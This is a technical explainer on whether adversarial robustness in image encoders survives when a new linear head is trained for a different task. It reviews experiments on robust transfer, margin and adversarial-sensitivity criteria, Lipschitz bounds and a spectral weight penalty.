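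If the encoder had no gain on $x_3$, the shift would be 0.1 and every point would still be classified correctly. For a general gain $a$, the shift is $0.1\,(1 + |a|)$, so the attack succeeds once $|a|$ exceeds 9.

Better training of the head cannot fix this. If the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common, no linear head on this encoder can classify more than half of the inputs correctly under attack, which is no better than guessing. Clean test accuracy and robust accuracy with the original head would both be 100%, so neither would reveal the fault.

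I built the example to fail, so it shows only that adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness with a new head. Real encoders may do better because they compute thousands of features through shared layers, and training that makes some features less sensitive to perturbations may do the same for others.

### How much robustness survives a new head

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, measured how robust real networks remain when their later layers are retrained. They took the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained a CIFAR-100 network in the same way, and divided each into 17 blocks. They reset the last block, retrained it on clean images for 20,000 steps with the rest frozen, and attacked the result with twenty-step PGD at 8/255. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on.

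When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final blocks of a robust network, robust accuracy did not fall, and it even rose slightly above the original 45.84% on CIFAR-10 and 22.76% on CIFAR-100. Once they retrained enough blocks, it dropped suddenly. They conclude that a network's robustness comes mainly from its deep features.

The classes stayed the same in that experiment, so the new head could rely on much the same combinations of features as the old one. Changing the task is a harder test. The table gives their results for a frozen encoder with a new linear head trained on clean images. It lists accuracy, in per cent, without attack and under twenty-step PGD. The last column gives the accuracy under attack of a whole network that they trained adversarially on the target task.

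| Pretraining → new task | Budget | Ordinary encoder | Robust encoder | Adversarial training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05 → 0.00 | 72.05 → 17.70 | 45.84 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66 → 0.00 | 41.59 → 11.63 | 22.76 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49 → 0.01 | 88.33 → 22.66 | 53.11 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84 → 0.05 | 68.88 → 15.21 | 29.54 |

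Some robustness clearly survives, since the ordinary encoders had almost none. But the transferred classifiers reached only 39% to 51% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training on the new task gave. The attacks used in these tests predate AutoAttack, so the true figures may be lower.

Another experiment by Shafahi and colleagues separates the effect of changing the classes from the effect of changing the image type. They split CIFAR-100 at random into two sets of 50 classes and trained a robust encoder on one set. Under attack, a new head for the same 50 classes had 25.16% accuracy, and a head for the other 50 had 15.86%. Because the images came from the same collection, changing the classes alone reduced robust accuracy by more than a third. This fits the argument about overlap between heads.

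Shafahi and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. They average the two heads' accuracies, which gives 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust, and say that this matches a network trained adversarially on all of CIFAR-100 (59.87% and 22.76%). But this average overstates how well the encoder transfers, because choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100, and one of the two heads classified the classes the encoder was trained on.

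Results from ImageNet encoders also vary. Nern and colleagues saw accuracy drop steeply under attack when they moved a robust ImageNet encoder to CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues first enlarged the CIFAR images to 224 × 224 pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

A deeper head did not destroy the robustness either. Shafahi and colleagues put up to five hidden layers of 2,048 units on the robust ImageNet encoder and trained them on clean CIFAR-100 images, and accuracy under PGD rose with depth. It also rose on the ordinary encoder, from 0.00% with no hidden layer to 6.61% with five, which made them suspect vanishing gradients. When the attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which does not saturate and so avoids this problem, the ordinary encoder's accuracy fell back to 0.00%, so its gain was an artefact. The robust encoder's accuracy held up under the same attack,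 so the robustness that came from its features was real.

Clean retraining on robust features takes little compute and gives partial robustness. According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), high robustness in transfer learning requires adversarial training during fine-tuning, which can take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### When a clean-trained head gives robustness away

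Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, doubted that Shafahi and colleagues' first result, in which the classes were unchanged, would hold in general. They froze many adversarially trained encoders and retrained only the linear layer for 15 epochs on clean images from the pretraining dataset. They attacked with 20-step PGD at the same $\ell_2$ budget as in adversarial training. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 before and after its head was retrained, in per cent.

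| $\ell_2$ budget | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34 → 88.78 | 68.30 → 67.16 | 63.68 → 64.16 | 36.07 → 36.67 |
| 1 | 80.14 → 82.53 | 51.44 → 46.77 | 57.97 → 57.60 | 22.50 → 21.44 |
| 2 | 64.43 → 72.23 | 33.38 → 20.36 | 49.73 → 52.34 | 13.07 → 8.16 |
| 3 | 59.25 → 67.69 | 22.85 → 8.71 | 37.41 → 46.03 | 9.54 → 4.05 |
| 4 | 46.54 → 56.48 | 16.26 → 4.87 | 27.42 → 39.56 | 6.35 → 1.67 |

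With few exceptions, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, and both changes grew with the budget. At a budget of 4, the CIFAR-10 classifier gained ten points of clean accuracy and lost 70% of its robust accuracy. The changes on ImageNet were in the same direction but smaller. For a ResNet-50 at a budget of 3, clean accuracy rose from 62.83% to 64.06% and robust accuracy fell from 38.94% to 34.53%.

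The encoder did not change, so the gain in clean accuracy must have come from information about the classes that the features already held but the original head did not use. That information must have been fragile. Shafahi and colleagues had speculated that a robust encoder works as a filter that ignores irrelevant parts of the image. If so, the filter still lets through a good deal of fragile information.

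An example shows why clean training would pick up such information. Suppose one feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches a two-class label 90% of the time. Another 400 features are noisy, each with a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the 400 has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. A head trained for clean accuracy will favour the average. But a perturbation that shifts each feature by 0.2 against the label moves the mean from 0.1 to $-0.1$, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. A head that used only the first feature would have 90% accuracy with or without the perturbation.

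*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* contains a theorem for data of this sort.

The proof in that 2018 paper covers linear classifiers. It shows that minimising the ordinary loss gives high clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss gives a robust classifier. In the paper's experiment on real data, the ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave them none. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated features also produced a robust classifier.

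That last result helps explain how robustness can survive clean training. If the available features are mostly stable, even a head trained without attacks must rely mostly on stable features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports a similar experiment with whole networks. The researchers altered the CIFAR-10 training images to contain only the features that a robust network uses, then trained a new network on them without attacks. The new network had 21.85% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.5, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training on the original images and 70.90% after adversarial training.

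The set-ups of Shafahi and of Carletti differ in several ways that could account for their different results:

- **Budget.** Shafahi and colleagues used one $\ell_\infty$ budget, 8/255. Carletti and colleagues used $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.5 to 5, and their large losses on CIFAR came at 2 and above.
- **Network.** Shafahi and colleagues retrained two networks (Carletti and colleagues count only one), both of the same wide design. The CIFAR networks in the later study were much narrower.
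- **Retraining.** Shafahi and colleagues also retrained the last batch-normalisation layer, and they used a small learning rate. A head that learns slowly may never come to rely on the weakly predictive features.

The budget probably matters most. Before retraining, the 8/255 networks had robust accuracies of 45.84% and 22.76%, close to the 51.44% and 22.50% of the ResNet-18 networks at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, where Carletti and colleagues measured losses of 4.67 and 1.06 points. The two studies therefore disagree by a few points on networks of similar robustness, and the large losses occurred at budgets that Shafahi and colleagues did not try. This explanation is still a guess, because no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

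### Adversarial training of the head alone

Adversarially training only the final layer may not make a classifier robust if its features come from ordinary training. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) tested this on CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. When an encoder from ordinary training was frozen and only the linear layer was trained on adversarial examples, the classifier's robust accuracy was 0%. The same kind of network, trained throughout with TRADES, had a robust accuracy of 28.67% under twenty-step PGD and 26.36% under GAMA, a stronger attack.

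Under attack, the trained head did no better than a head that ignored the image and always predicted the same class, which would have scored 1%. The cause is probably the same as in the worked example, where every feature that predicts the label also changes too much under attack. The test covered only one architecture and one dataset, but the ordinary encoders in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments failed just as completely with clean-trained heads.

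When the features are robust, the choice of final layer determines how much of that robustness the classifier keeps, but ordinary features have no robustness to keep. Robust features can also lose their robustness easily. Addepalli and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network on clean images removed almost all of it.

### Higher accuracy after transfer is a different finding

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNets on ImageNet with a range of $\ell_2$ budgets, moved them to 12 other classification datasets, and compared the best robust encoder with the best ordinary one on unaltered images. Their statement that "robust models transfer better" therefore concerns clean accuracy, though researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that robustness carries over to new tasks.

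With frozen features and a new linear classifier, the robust encoder was more accurate than the standard one on 11 of the 12 datasets. The gap ranged from 0.2 points on photographs of pets to 14 on CIFAR-10 (95.53% against 81.31%) and 21 on CIFAR-100 (81.08% against 60.14%). After full fine-tuning, the robust encoder was more accurate on 10 datasets, mostly by about a point. This is surprising because the robust encoders were less accurate on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues attribute the result to better features, and they distinguish their question from that of Shafahi and colleagues, who studied robustness on the new task.

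The two studies' results differ even on clean accuracy. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, the robust encoder was always less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images. This may be partly because Salman and colleagues chose the best budget for each dataset, whereas Shafahi and colleagues used a single one. Differences between the ordinary baselines may also contribute. Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 90.49% on CIFAR-10 with a new linear head, nine points above the best ordinary encoder in Salman and colleagues' study, so the large margins on CIFAR may partly reflect how each team trained the head.

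The budgets that gave the best clean accuracy are another reason not to treat the result as evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the best $\ell_2$ budgets were 3 and 1, and on the other ten datasets they were about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspect that this is due to the detail in the images. Training against a large budget makes an encoder insensitive to small differences, which some tasks depend on. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over many new ones, so the differences between CIFAR classes become large enough for the encoder to detect. When they shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, the datasets behaved almost identically to CIFAR.

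So for most tasks, the encoder with the best clean accuracy was trained against very weak attacks. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3 on a 224 × 224 colour image allows an average change of about 0.2/255 per pixel value, roughly a fortieth of the usual 8/255.

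## What must a feature extractor satisfy for a new linear head to be robust?

When a user trains a new head on clean images, much of the encoder's robustness carries over to some tasks and almost none to others. Theory explains part of this difference by comparing how far an attacker can move the features with how far those features lie from the new head's decision boundary. For given images and a given attack budget, the encoder alone determines how far the features can move, while their distance from the boundary also depends on the head.

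### How far can the features move before the prediction changes?

Suppose the classifier assigns $x$ to class $y$. An attacker who displaces the features by $\Delta$ changes its lead over a rival class $j$, the score gap $(W_y - W_j)\,g(x)$, by $(W_y - W_j)\,\Delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths:

$$|(W_y - W_j)\,\Delta| \le \|W_y - W_j\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2 .$$

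So the gap stays positive as long as $\|\Delta\|_2$ is smaller than the gap divided by $\|W_y - W_j\|_2$. The same must hold for every rival class, which gives the criterion that Nern and colleagues proved. The prediction at $x$ cannot change if every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{(W_y - W_j)\,g(x)}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

The right-hand side is the margin. If the only rival class scores 3 below the predicted class and the weight difference has norm 2, the features can move any distance less than 1.5 without changing the prediction. If a second rival scores 4 below but its weight difference has norm 4, the features need to move only 1.0 to reach the decision boundary with that class. The margin is then 1.0, and the nearest boundary is not the one with the second-highest-scoring class.

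The margin is the distance in feature space from $g(x)$ to the nearest boundary between class $y$ and another class. Multiplying $W$ by a positive constant scales the gap and the norm equally, which leaves the margin unchanged, so the large head weights that can make PGD fail cannot inflate it.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary for robustness, because the two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only when $\Delta$ is parallel to $W_y - W_j$. A displacement of the same length in any other direction reduces the gap between the logits of $y$ and $j$ by less than the criterion allows for.

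### The AS score and the bound on the loss

The left-hand side of the criterion belongs to a single image. Averaging its worst case over $n$ images gives the adversarial sensitivity score:

$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 .$$

This formula doesn't contain $W$ or $y$, so anyone with the encoder and some unlabelled images can compute the score before choosing a downstream task. The computation uses PGD to maximize the feature displacement instead of the loss. PGD starts from a slightly altered copy of the image because the displacement at the original image is zero and its gradient gives no direction. PGD may miss the largest displacement, so a measured AS score is a lower bound on the true one. If an image meets the criterion with the displacement PGD finds, that is strong evidence that it is robust, but not proof.

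Nern and colleagues use the score to bound how much an attack can raise the average loss. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over the choice of images,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; L(W)\,C_1\,\mathrm{AS} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ are the expected losses on clean and on attacked images, $C_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and $C_2$ is the largest value the loss can take. $L(W)$ is a norm of the head, and which norm it is depends on the loss function. For cross-entropy it is the length of the longest row of $W$.

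For cross-entropy, the argument has four steps:

1. The score of class $i$ changes by $W_i\,\Delta$, which is at most $\|W_i\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2$ by Cauchy–Schwarz.
2. If no score changes by more than $t$, no gap between two scores changes by more than $2t$. Cross-entropy depends only on these gaps and changes by at most $2t$, so $C_1 = 2$.
3. The perturbation that raises the loss most may differ from the one that moves the features most, but it cannot move them further. The maximum displacement therefore covers it.
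4. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true mean, adds the last term. With 10,000 images and $\rho = 0.05$, this term is about 1.4% of $C_2$.

The last step requires images that were not used to train the head. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) proves a bound of the same form, with a task-independent penalty instead of the AS score.

The bound multiplies the AS score by $L(W)$, which is a reason to keep the head's weights small. Nern and colleagues tested this by penalizing the squared weights while training new heads on a robust CIFAR-100 encoder. For the CIFAR-10 task, the penalty reduced the length of the longest row of $W$ from 4.4 to 2.1 and the gap between adversarial and clean loss from 0.74 to 0.46. On a robust ImageNet encoder, it reduced the gap for CIFAR-10 only from 4.14 to 3.57 and made no difference for a dataset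 of landscape photographs.

A smaller loss gap does not necessarily mean higher robust accuracy, though, because halving every weight in $W$ halves the main term of the bound without changing any decision. A weight penalty can also change the directions of the head's rows, which may enlarge the margins, but the comparison covered only losses, so it cannot separate this effect from that of scaling.

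The bound is also far larger than the increase in loss that attacks achieve. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the main term is $2 \times 4.4 \times 0.98 \approx 8.6$, while the measured gap is 0.74. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so a guarantee that the loss rises by at most 8.6 rules out very little. Across the six combinations of encoder and task, the main term was 12 to 55 times the measured gap.

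Bounds this loose are common. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) derives a different robustness bound and tests it on a two-class version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The bound was about ten times the measured loss difference but correlated closely with it. Such bounds are more useful for comparing cases than for predicting a value.

### From feature displacement to adversarial distance

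An attacker's budget applies to pixels, not features. To turn the margin into an adversarial distance, one has to know how strongly the encoder magnifies changes to its input. Follow the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ and add up the small feature changes along the way:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 J_g(x+t\delta)\,\delta\;dt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\Delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 \max_{\|z-x\|_2\le R}\|J_g(z)\|_2 ,$$

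for any $\delta$ no longer than a chosen radius $R$. The spectral norm $\|J_g(z)\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $g$ magnifies a very small change at the point $z$. A successful attack has to move the features by at least the margin, and therefore

$$\text{adversarial distance of } x \;\ge\; \frac{\text{margin of } x}{\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le R}\|J_g(z)\|_2}.$$

Yang and colleagues' lower bound implies that if the margin is 1.5 and the Jacobian norm is at most 5, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.3 can change the prediction.

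The guarantee cannot exceed $R$, because the argument covers only perturbations of length up to $R$. With $R = 0.2$, the example gives 0.2 instead of 0.3. A larger $R$ can also weaken the guarantee, because the maximum Jacobian norm is then taken over more points. If the norm reached 10 somewhere within $R = 1$, the guarantee would fall to 0.15. One can try several values of $R$ and keep the largest guarantee.

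The idea comes from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which gives a lower bound on how far an individual input must move to change a whole classifier's prediction. In the Euclidean case, the denominator of the bound is the largest norm of $\nabla f_y - \nabla f_j$, the gradient of the score gap, within the radius. For a linear classifier, the bound equals the true distance. The paper uses a local maximum because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, and a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space would reflect only the sharp transitions. In its experiments, local estimates of the Lipschitz constant were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

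Many papers still use the global form because it is simpler. In this form, an image with margin $q(x)$ is safe against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size up to $q(x)/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the same relation to detect attacks. An attacker limited to small perturbations can push an image across the boundary but not far beyond it, so a very small margin may indicate an attack.

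Yang and colleagues' version replaces the gradient of the score gap with the product $\|W_y-W_j\|_2\,\|J_g\|_2$, which separates the head from the encoder. This is less precise, as the earlier worked example illustrates. Its encoder, $g(x) = (x_1,\; x_2 + 10\,x_3)$, has a Jacobian norm of $\sqrt{101}$, about 10.05, at every point.

The original head used only the first feature, so an input with $x_1 = 1$ has a margin of 1. The attacker must move $x_1$ by 1 to flip the prediction, and Hein and Andriushchenko's bound also gives 1. The separated bound gives $1/10.05$, or about 0.1, which is ten times too low. The later head used the second feature. For an input with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, both bounds give the true distance, 0.1.

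So the separated bound is pessimistic for heads that ignore the encoder's sensitive directions and accurate for heads that depend on them. This pessimism is useful in pretraining because the Jacobian norm reveals the factor of 10 without any head, whereas robust accuracy with the original head was 100% and gave no sign of it.

The maximum over the ball is very hard to compute for a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko worked it out for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and they note that the amount of computation grows rapidly with more layers. Yang and colleagues instead use the Jacobian norm at $x$ alone and derive from it a penalty on the encoder's weights, but this loses the guarantee.

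### What pretraining controls and what the head sets

Yang and colleagues write the margin as $\theta_x\,\|g(x)\|_2$, where $\theta_x$ is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the weight difference $W_y - W_j$. Pretraining sets the feature vector's length and the Jacobian norm, and the downstream head sets the cosine.

They also work out what a head trained by gradient descent would do in an idealised case, neural collapse, a pattern that other researchers have observed in classifiers after long training. The features of all images in a class coincide at one point, and the points for the $K$ classes have length 1 and are as far from one another as possible. If the head's weights start near zero, gradient descent pulls row $W_k$ towards the feature vector $z_k$ of its class. For two classes $c$ and $k$ the cosine is then about

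$$\theta_x \approx \frac{1 - z_k^{\top} z_c}{\|z_c - z_k\|_2}.$$

The dot product $z_k^{\top}z_c$ is $-1/(K-1)$ in this arrangement, so for ten classes $\theta_x$ is about 0.75. The features have length 1, so the margin is also about 0.75. This is half the distance between the two class points, so the head places the boundary midway between them. The encoder contributes to the margin through the distance it puts between classes, and the displacement an attacker can cause has to stay below half of that distance.

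A network collapses only the classes it trains on, though, and a pretrained encoder has usually never seen the downstream labels. Its features for a downstream class will therefore spread out, and some will lie close to another class. Training the head on clean images also may not put the boundary in the safest place. When Carletti and colleagues retrained the heads of robust encoders, the new heads often had higher clean accuracy but much lower robust accuracy than the originals. The criterion accounts for this through the margin, which can shrink even if the AS score stays the same.

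This division holds only while the encoder is frozen. Full fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images raised the AS score of Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 encoder from 0.98 to 8.93, so a score measured before fine-tuning does not describe the fine-tuned network.

### Does the AS score predict downstream robustness?

Nern and colleagues tested the theory on two convolutional encoders that other teams had adversarially trained, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze both encoders and trained linear heads on clean images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They ran 20-step PGD against the complete classifier, and separately against the features to get the AS score.

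The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder, so rows for different encoders are not comparable. The last column gives the share of test images that met the criterion.

| Encoder and budget | Downstream task | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
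| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The ImageNet encoder gives the clearest result. Its AS score on ImageNet was 1.27. On Intel Image the score was about twice that, and the classifier kept most of its accuracy under attack. The score was 12 times the ImageNet value on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell to 16%, and 42 times on Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy fell to 0%. Clean accuracy was 87% or higher on all three new tasks, so it did not reveal the loss of robustness.

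The CIFAR-100 encoder had a score of 1.0 on its own pretraining data, and its downstream scores were all within about a factor of two of that. Within this range, the score did not rank the tasks correctly by robustness. The score on Fashion-MNIST was twice that on CIFAR-10, yet the classifier kept two thirds of its clean accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. The score does not account for the margin, and the Fashion-MNIST classes may lie further apart. Six cases are few, but they suggest that the score can detect a large failure but cannot rank encoders or tasks whose scores are close.

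Every image that met the criterion also withstood the attack, as the theorem requires, but the criterion missed many images that survived. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, it identified 18% to 46% of the images that survived PGD across three tasks. With the ImageNet encoder, it identified about two thirds of the survivors on Intel Image. On CIFAR-10 with the same encoder, 16% of images survived and almost none met the criterion. These shares are not precise, since an appendix table for the CIFAR-100 encoder gives 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1% for the same three tasks.

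Images that meet the criterion should also withstand somewhat larger perturbations, because the bound assumes the worst direction. Nern and colleagues tested this by doubling the attack budget from 8/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy was 18.4% on CIFAR-10, 28.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 31.4% on Intel Image, in each case higher than the share of images that had met the criterion at 8/255. They conclude that most of the images that met the criterion also withstood the stronger attack. This is plausible, but the percentages don't show that the same images are in both groups.

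The loss bound also held for regression. Nern and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to estimate the orientation of simple shapes, then trained new heads to predict orientation, size or position. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, the AS score was 2.29 after adversarial pretraining, 23.80 after ordinary pretraining and 29.25 for a network with random weights. The normalised loss gaps were at most 0.10 with the adversarially pretrained encoder and at least 1.20 with the other two.

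### Distribution shift breaks the forecast

An AS score on the pretraining data doesn't predict the score on images of a different kind. The encoder that scored 1.27 on ImageNet scored 53.2 on pictures of clothing. A user needs to compute the score on images from their own task, which doesn't require labels, and compare it with the encoder's score on its pretraining data, as Nern and colleagues recommend. If both scores are similarly small, robustness should carry over under linear probing, but if the score on the new task is much higher, it probably won't.

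To see what causes the higher scores, they enlarged the 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images by different amounts before passing them to the ImageNet encoder, and trained a new linear head for each amount.

| Image size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (1/255) | AS score | Met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 92% | 16% | 15.7 | 0.1% |
| 128 × 128 | 86% | 57% | 12.7 | 0.2% |
| 64 × 64 | 64% | 48% | 8.2 | 0.1% |

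Halving the image size more than tripled robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by six points. The AS score fell by only a fifth and was still ten times the score on ImageNet. A user who relied on the score alone would have rejected a classifier that kept about two thirds of its accuracy under attack. A high score is therefore a reason to test the complete classifier, but not enough to rule out an encoder.

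Shafahi and colleagues' transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 was more robust, probably because of the encoders or how the heads were trained. Enlargement can't explain the difference, since they enlarged the images almost as much.

When the shift is gradual, the AS score follows it well. Nern and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise or blur to CIFAR-100 and trained a new head on each version. At the strongest blur, the score rose from 0.835 to 1.195 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%. With noise, the score rose to 0.949 and robust accuracy fell to 40.9%. At every step in both series, a higher score came with lower robust accuracy. The score probably worked better here than across unrelated datasets because the encoder and the classes did not change.

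### Why scores of different encoders are not comparable

Multiplying all the features of an encoder $g$ by 10 increases both the AS score and the Jacobian norm tenfold. If the head's weights are then divided by 10, the classifier $W g(x)$ is the same function as before, with the same adversarial examples. A nonzero AS score can therefore be rescaled to any positive value without changing robustness. Yang and colleagues make the same observation about the length of the features, which a downstream head can compensate for by rescaling its weights.

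The scores of 1.0 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1.27 for the ImageNet encoder therefore do not show which is more robust, even apart from the different perturbation budgets. Measuring displacement relative to the margin avoids this problem because both grow by the same factor when the features are rescaled, but the margin can't be computed without a head.

Another remedy is to compare the displacement with typical distances between clean images in the same feature space. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) proposes several such measures. One is a quantile, the share of pairs of clean images whose features are closer together than those of an image and its attacked version. Another, breakaway risk, is the probability that an attacked image is closer in feature space to another randomly chosen image than to its own original. Rescaling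 the features does not change either measure.

They measured seven ordinary ResNet-50 encoders, six self-supervised and one supervised. After 50 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale (about 13/255), the median quantile was 99.9% for all seven, meaning the attack moved a typical image's representation further than the distance between almost any two unrelated photographs. The encoders differed under weaker attacks, but none was best on every measure. AMDIM, one of the self-supervised methods, had the highest breakaway risk of the seven but did best on several other measures.

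Better label-free robustness scores did not always come with a safer downstream classifier. Petrov and Kwiatkowska adversarially fine-tuned one encoder, MoCo v2, without labels. In the most robust version, the share of attacked images whose nearest neighbour was still their own original rose from 0% to 64.4%. They also altered photographs of cats to give them the encoder features of dogs, and the reverse, and passed them to a linear classifier that the attacker could not see. With three attack steps, the attack's success rate fell from 34.2% for the original encoder to 15.2%, but with 50 steps it fell only from 76.4% to 71.9%. They point out that a person could more easily notice the changes needed to fool the fine-tuned encoder, which the success rate doesn't measure.

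### Heads that are not linear

Both theorems of Nern and colleagues assume a linear head. The same reasoning works for a deeper head if one replaces $\|W_y - W_j\|_2$ by the Lipschitz constant of the head's score gap, but this constant can be large for a head with several layers, and the encoder's training does not affect it. Segmentation and object detection heads have several layers, so a low AS score guarantees less robustness for them than for a linear classifier. Some newer theory has no separate head. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, so its guarantees do not cover retrained heads.

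### Small displacement is not enough

An encoder that maps every image to the same vector has an AS score and a Jacobian norm of zero. Because its features never change, it meets the criterion for any head that scores one class above the rest. However, the resulting classifier assigns every image to that class, so its accuracy on a balanced ten-class task is 10%. An objective that only rewards stable features can lead to this solution, which researchers call collapse.

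Useless features can also have a low AS score without being constant. In the experiment with simple shapes, the untrained network scored 1.69 under $\ell_2$ attacks, and the ordinarily pretrained one scored 3.15. So the encoder has to keep the displacement caused by an attack small compared with the distance between classes.

A more exact condition uses the set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach from an image within the budget. If the reachable sets of two images from different classes share a point, no head can classify both correctly under attack. In the worked example with a gain of 10, the second feature can range from $-0.1$ to $2.1$ for an input with $x_2 = 1$, and from $-2.1$ to $0.1$ for an input with $x_2 = -1$. These ranges overlap, so no new head could make that encoder robust.

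For two classes, a robust linear head exists exactly when some flat boundary separates every reachable point of one class from every reachable point of the other. If a reachable set from one class lies between two from the other, no linear head is robust, even if none of the sets overlap.

This condition depends on labels, because only images from different classes have to stay apart. Someone who pretrains an encoder for unknown tasks doesn't know which pairs those will be. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measure robustness as if every pair had to stay apart, and note that this makes robustness without labels a stronger requirement than robustness for a particular classification task.

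## Does penalising only the feature extractor's weights make later classifiers robust?

If an encoder magnifies input changes less while keeping the classes equally far apart, later heads have larger adversarial distances. To discourage magnification, Yang and colleagues add a penalty on the encoder's weights, called rep-spectral, to the pretraining loss. The penalty needs no labels, head or adversarial examples. It increased adversarial distances in their experiments, but only slightly after self-supervised pretraining, and they tested it against a single attack.

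### From the Jacobian norm to the penalty

Yang and colleagues start from the lower bound on adversarial distance but evaluate the encoder's Jacobian norm only at the image $x$. The bound is then no longer guaranteed, because an encoder can be flat at $x$ and steep a short distance away.

Even the norm at $x$ takes a lot of time and memory to penalise directly, so they replace it with a bound that depends only on the weights. Write $A_1,\dots,A_m$ for the weight matrices of the encoder's layers and $\sigma(A)$ for the spectral norm of $A$. The Jacobian is then

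$$J_g(x) = D_m A_m \cdots D_1 A_1,$$

where each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes at that layer. If no slope exceeds 1, as with ReLU, no $D_l$ can lengthen a vector, and so

$$\|J_g(x)\|_2 \le \sigma(A_1)\,\sigma(A_2)\cdots\sigma(A_m).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $x$, so it bounds the Jacobian norm at every point and is a Lipschitz constant for the whole encoder. This restores the guarantee in principle, but in practice the bound is usually far too large to be useful. For example, a chain of 17 layers, each with spectral norm 2, has a bound of $2^{17}$, or 131,072.

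The true norm can be much smaller than the bound because the direction that one layer magnifies most may not be the one that the next layer magnifies most. For example, if $A_1$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and $A_2$ does the reverse, their product is the identity, which has norm 1, but the bound is 100.

Yang and colleagues then replace the product with a sum of squares, which is easier to differentiate. The rep-spectral penalty is

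$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\sigma(A_l)^2,$$

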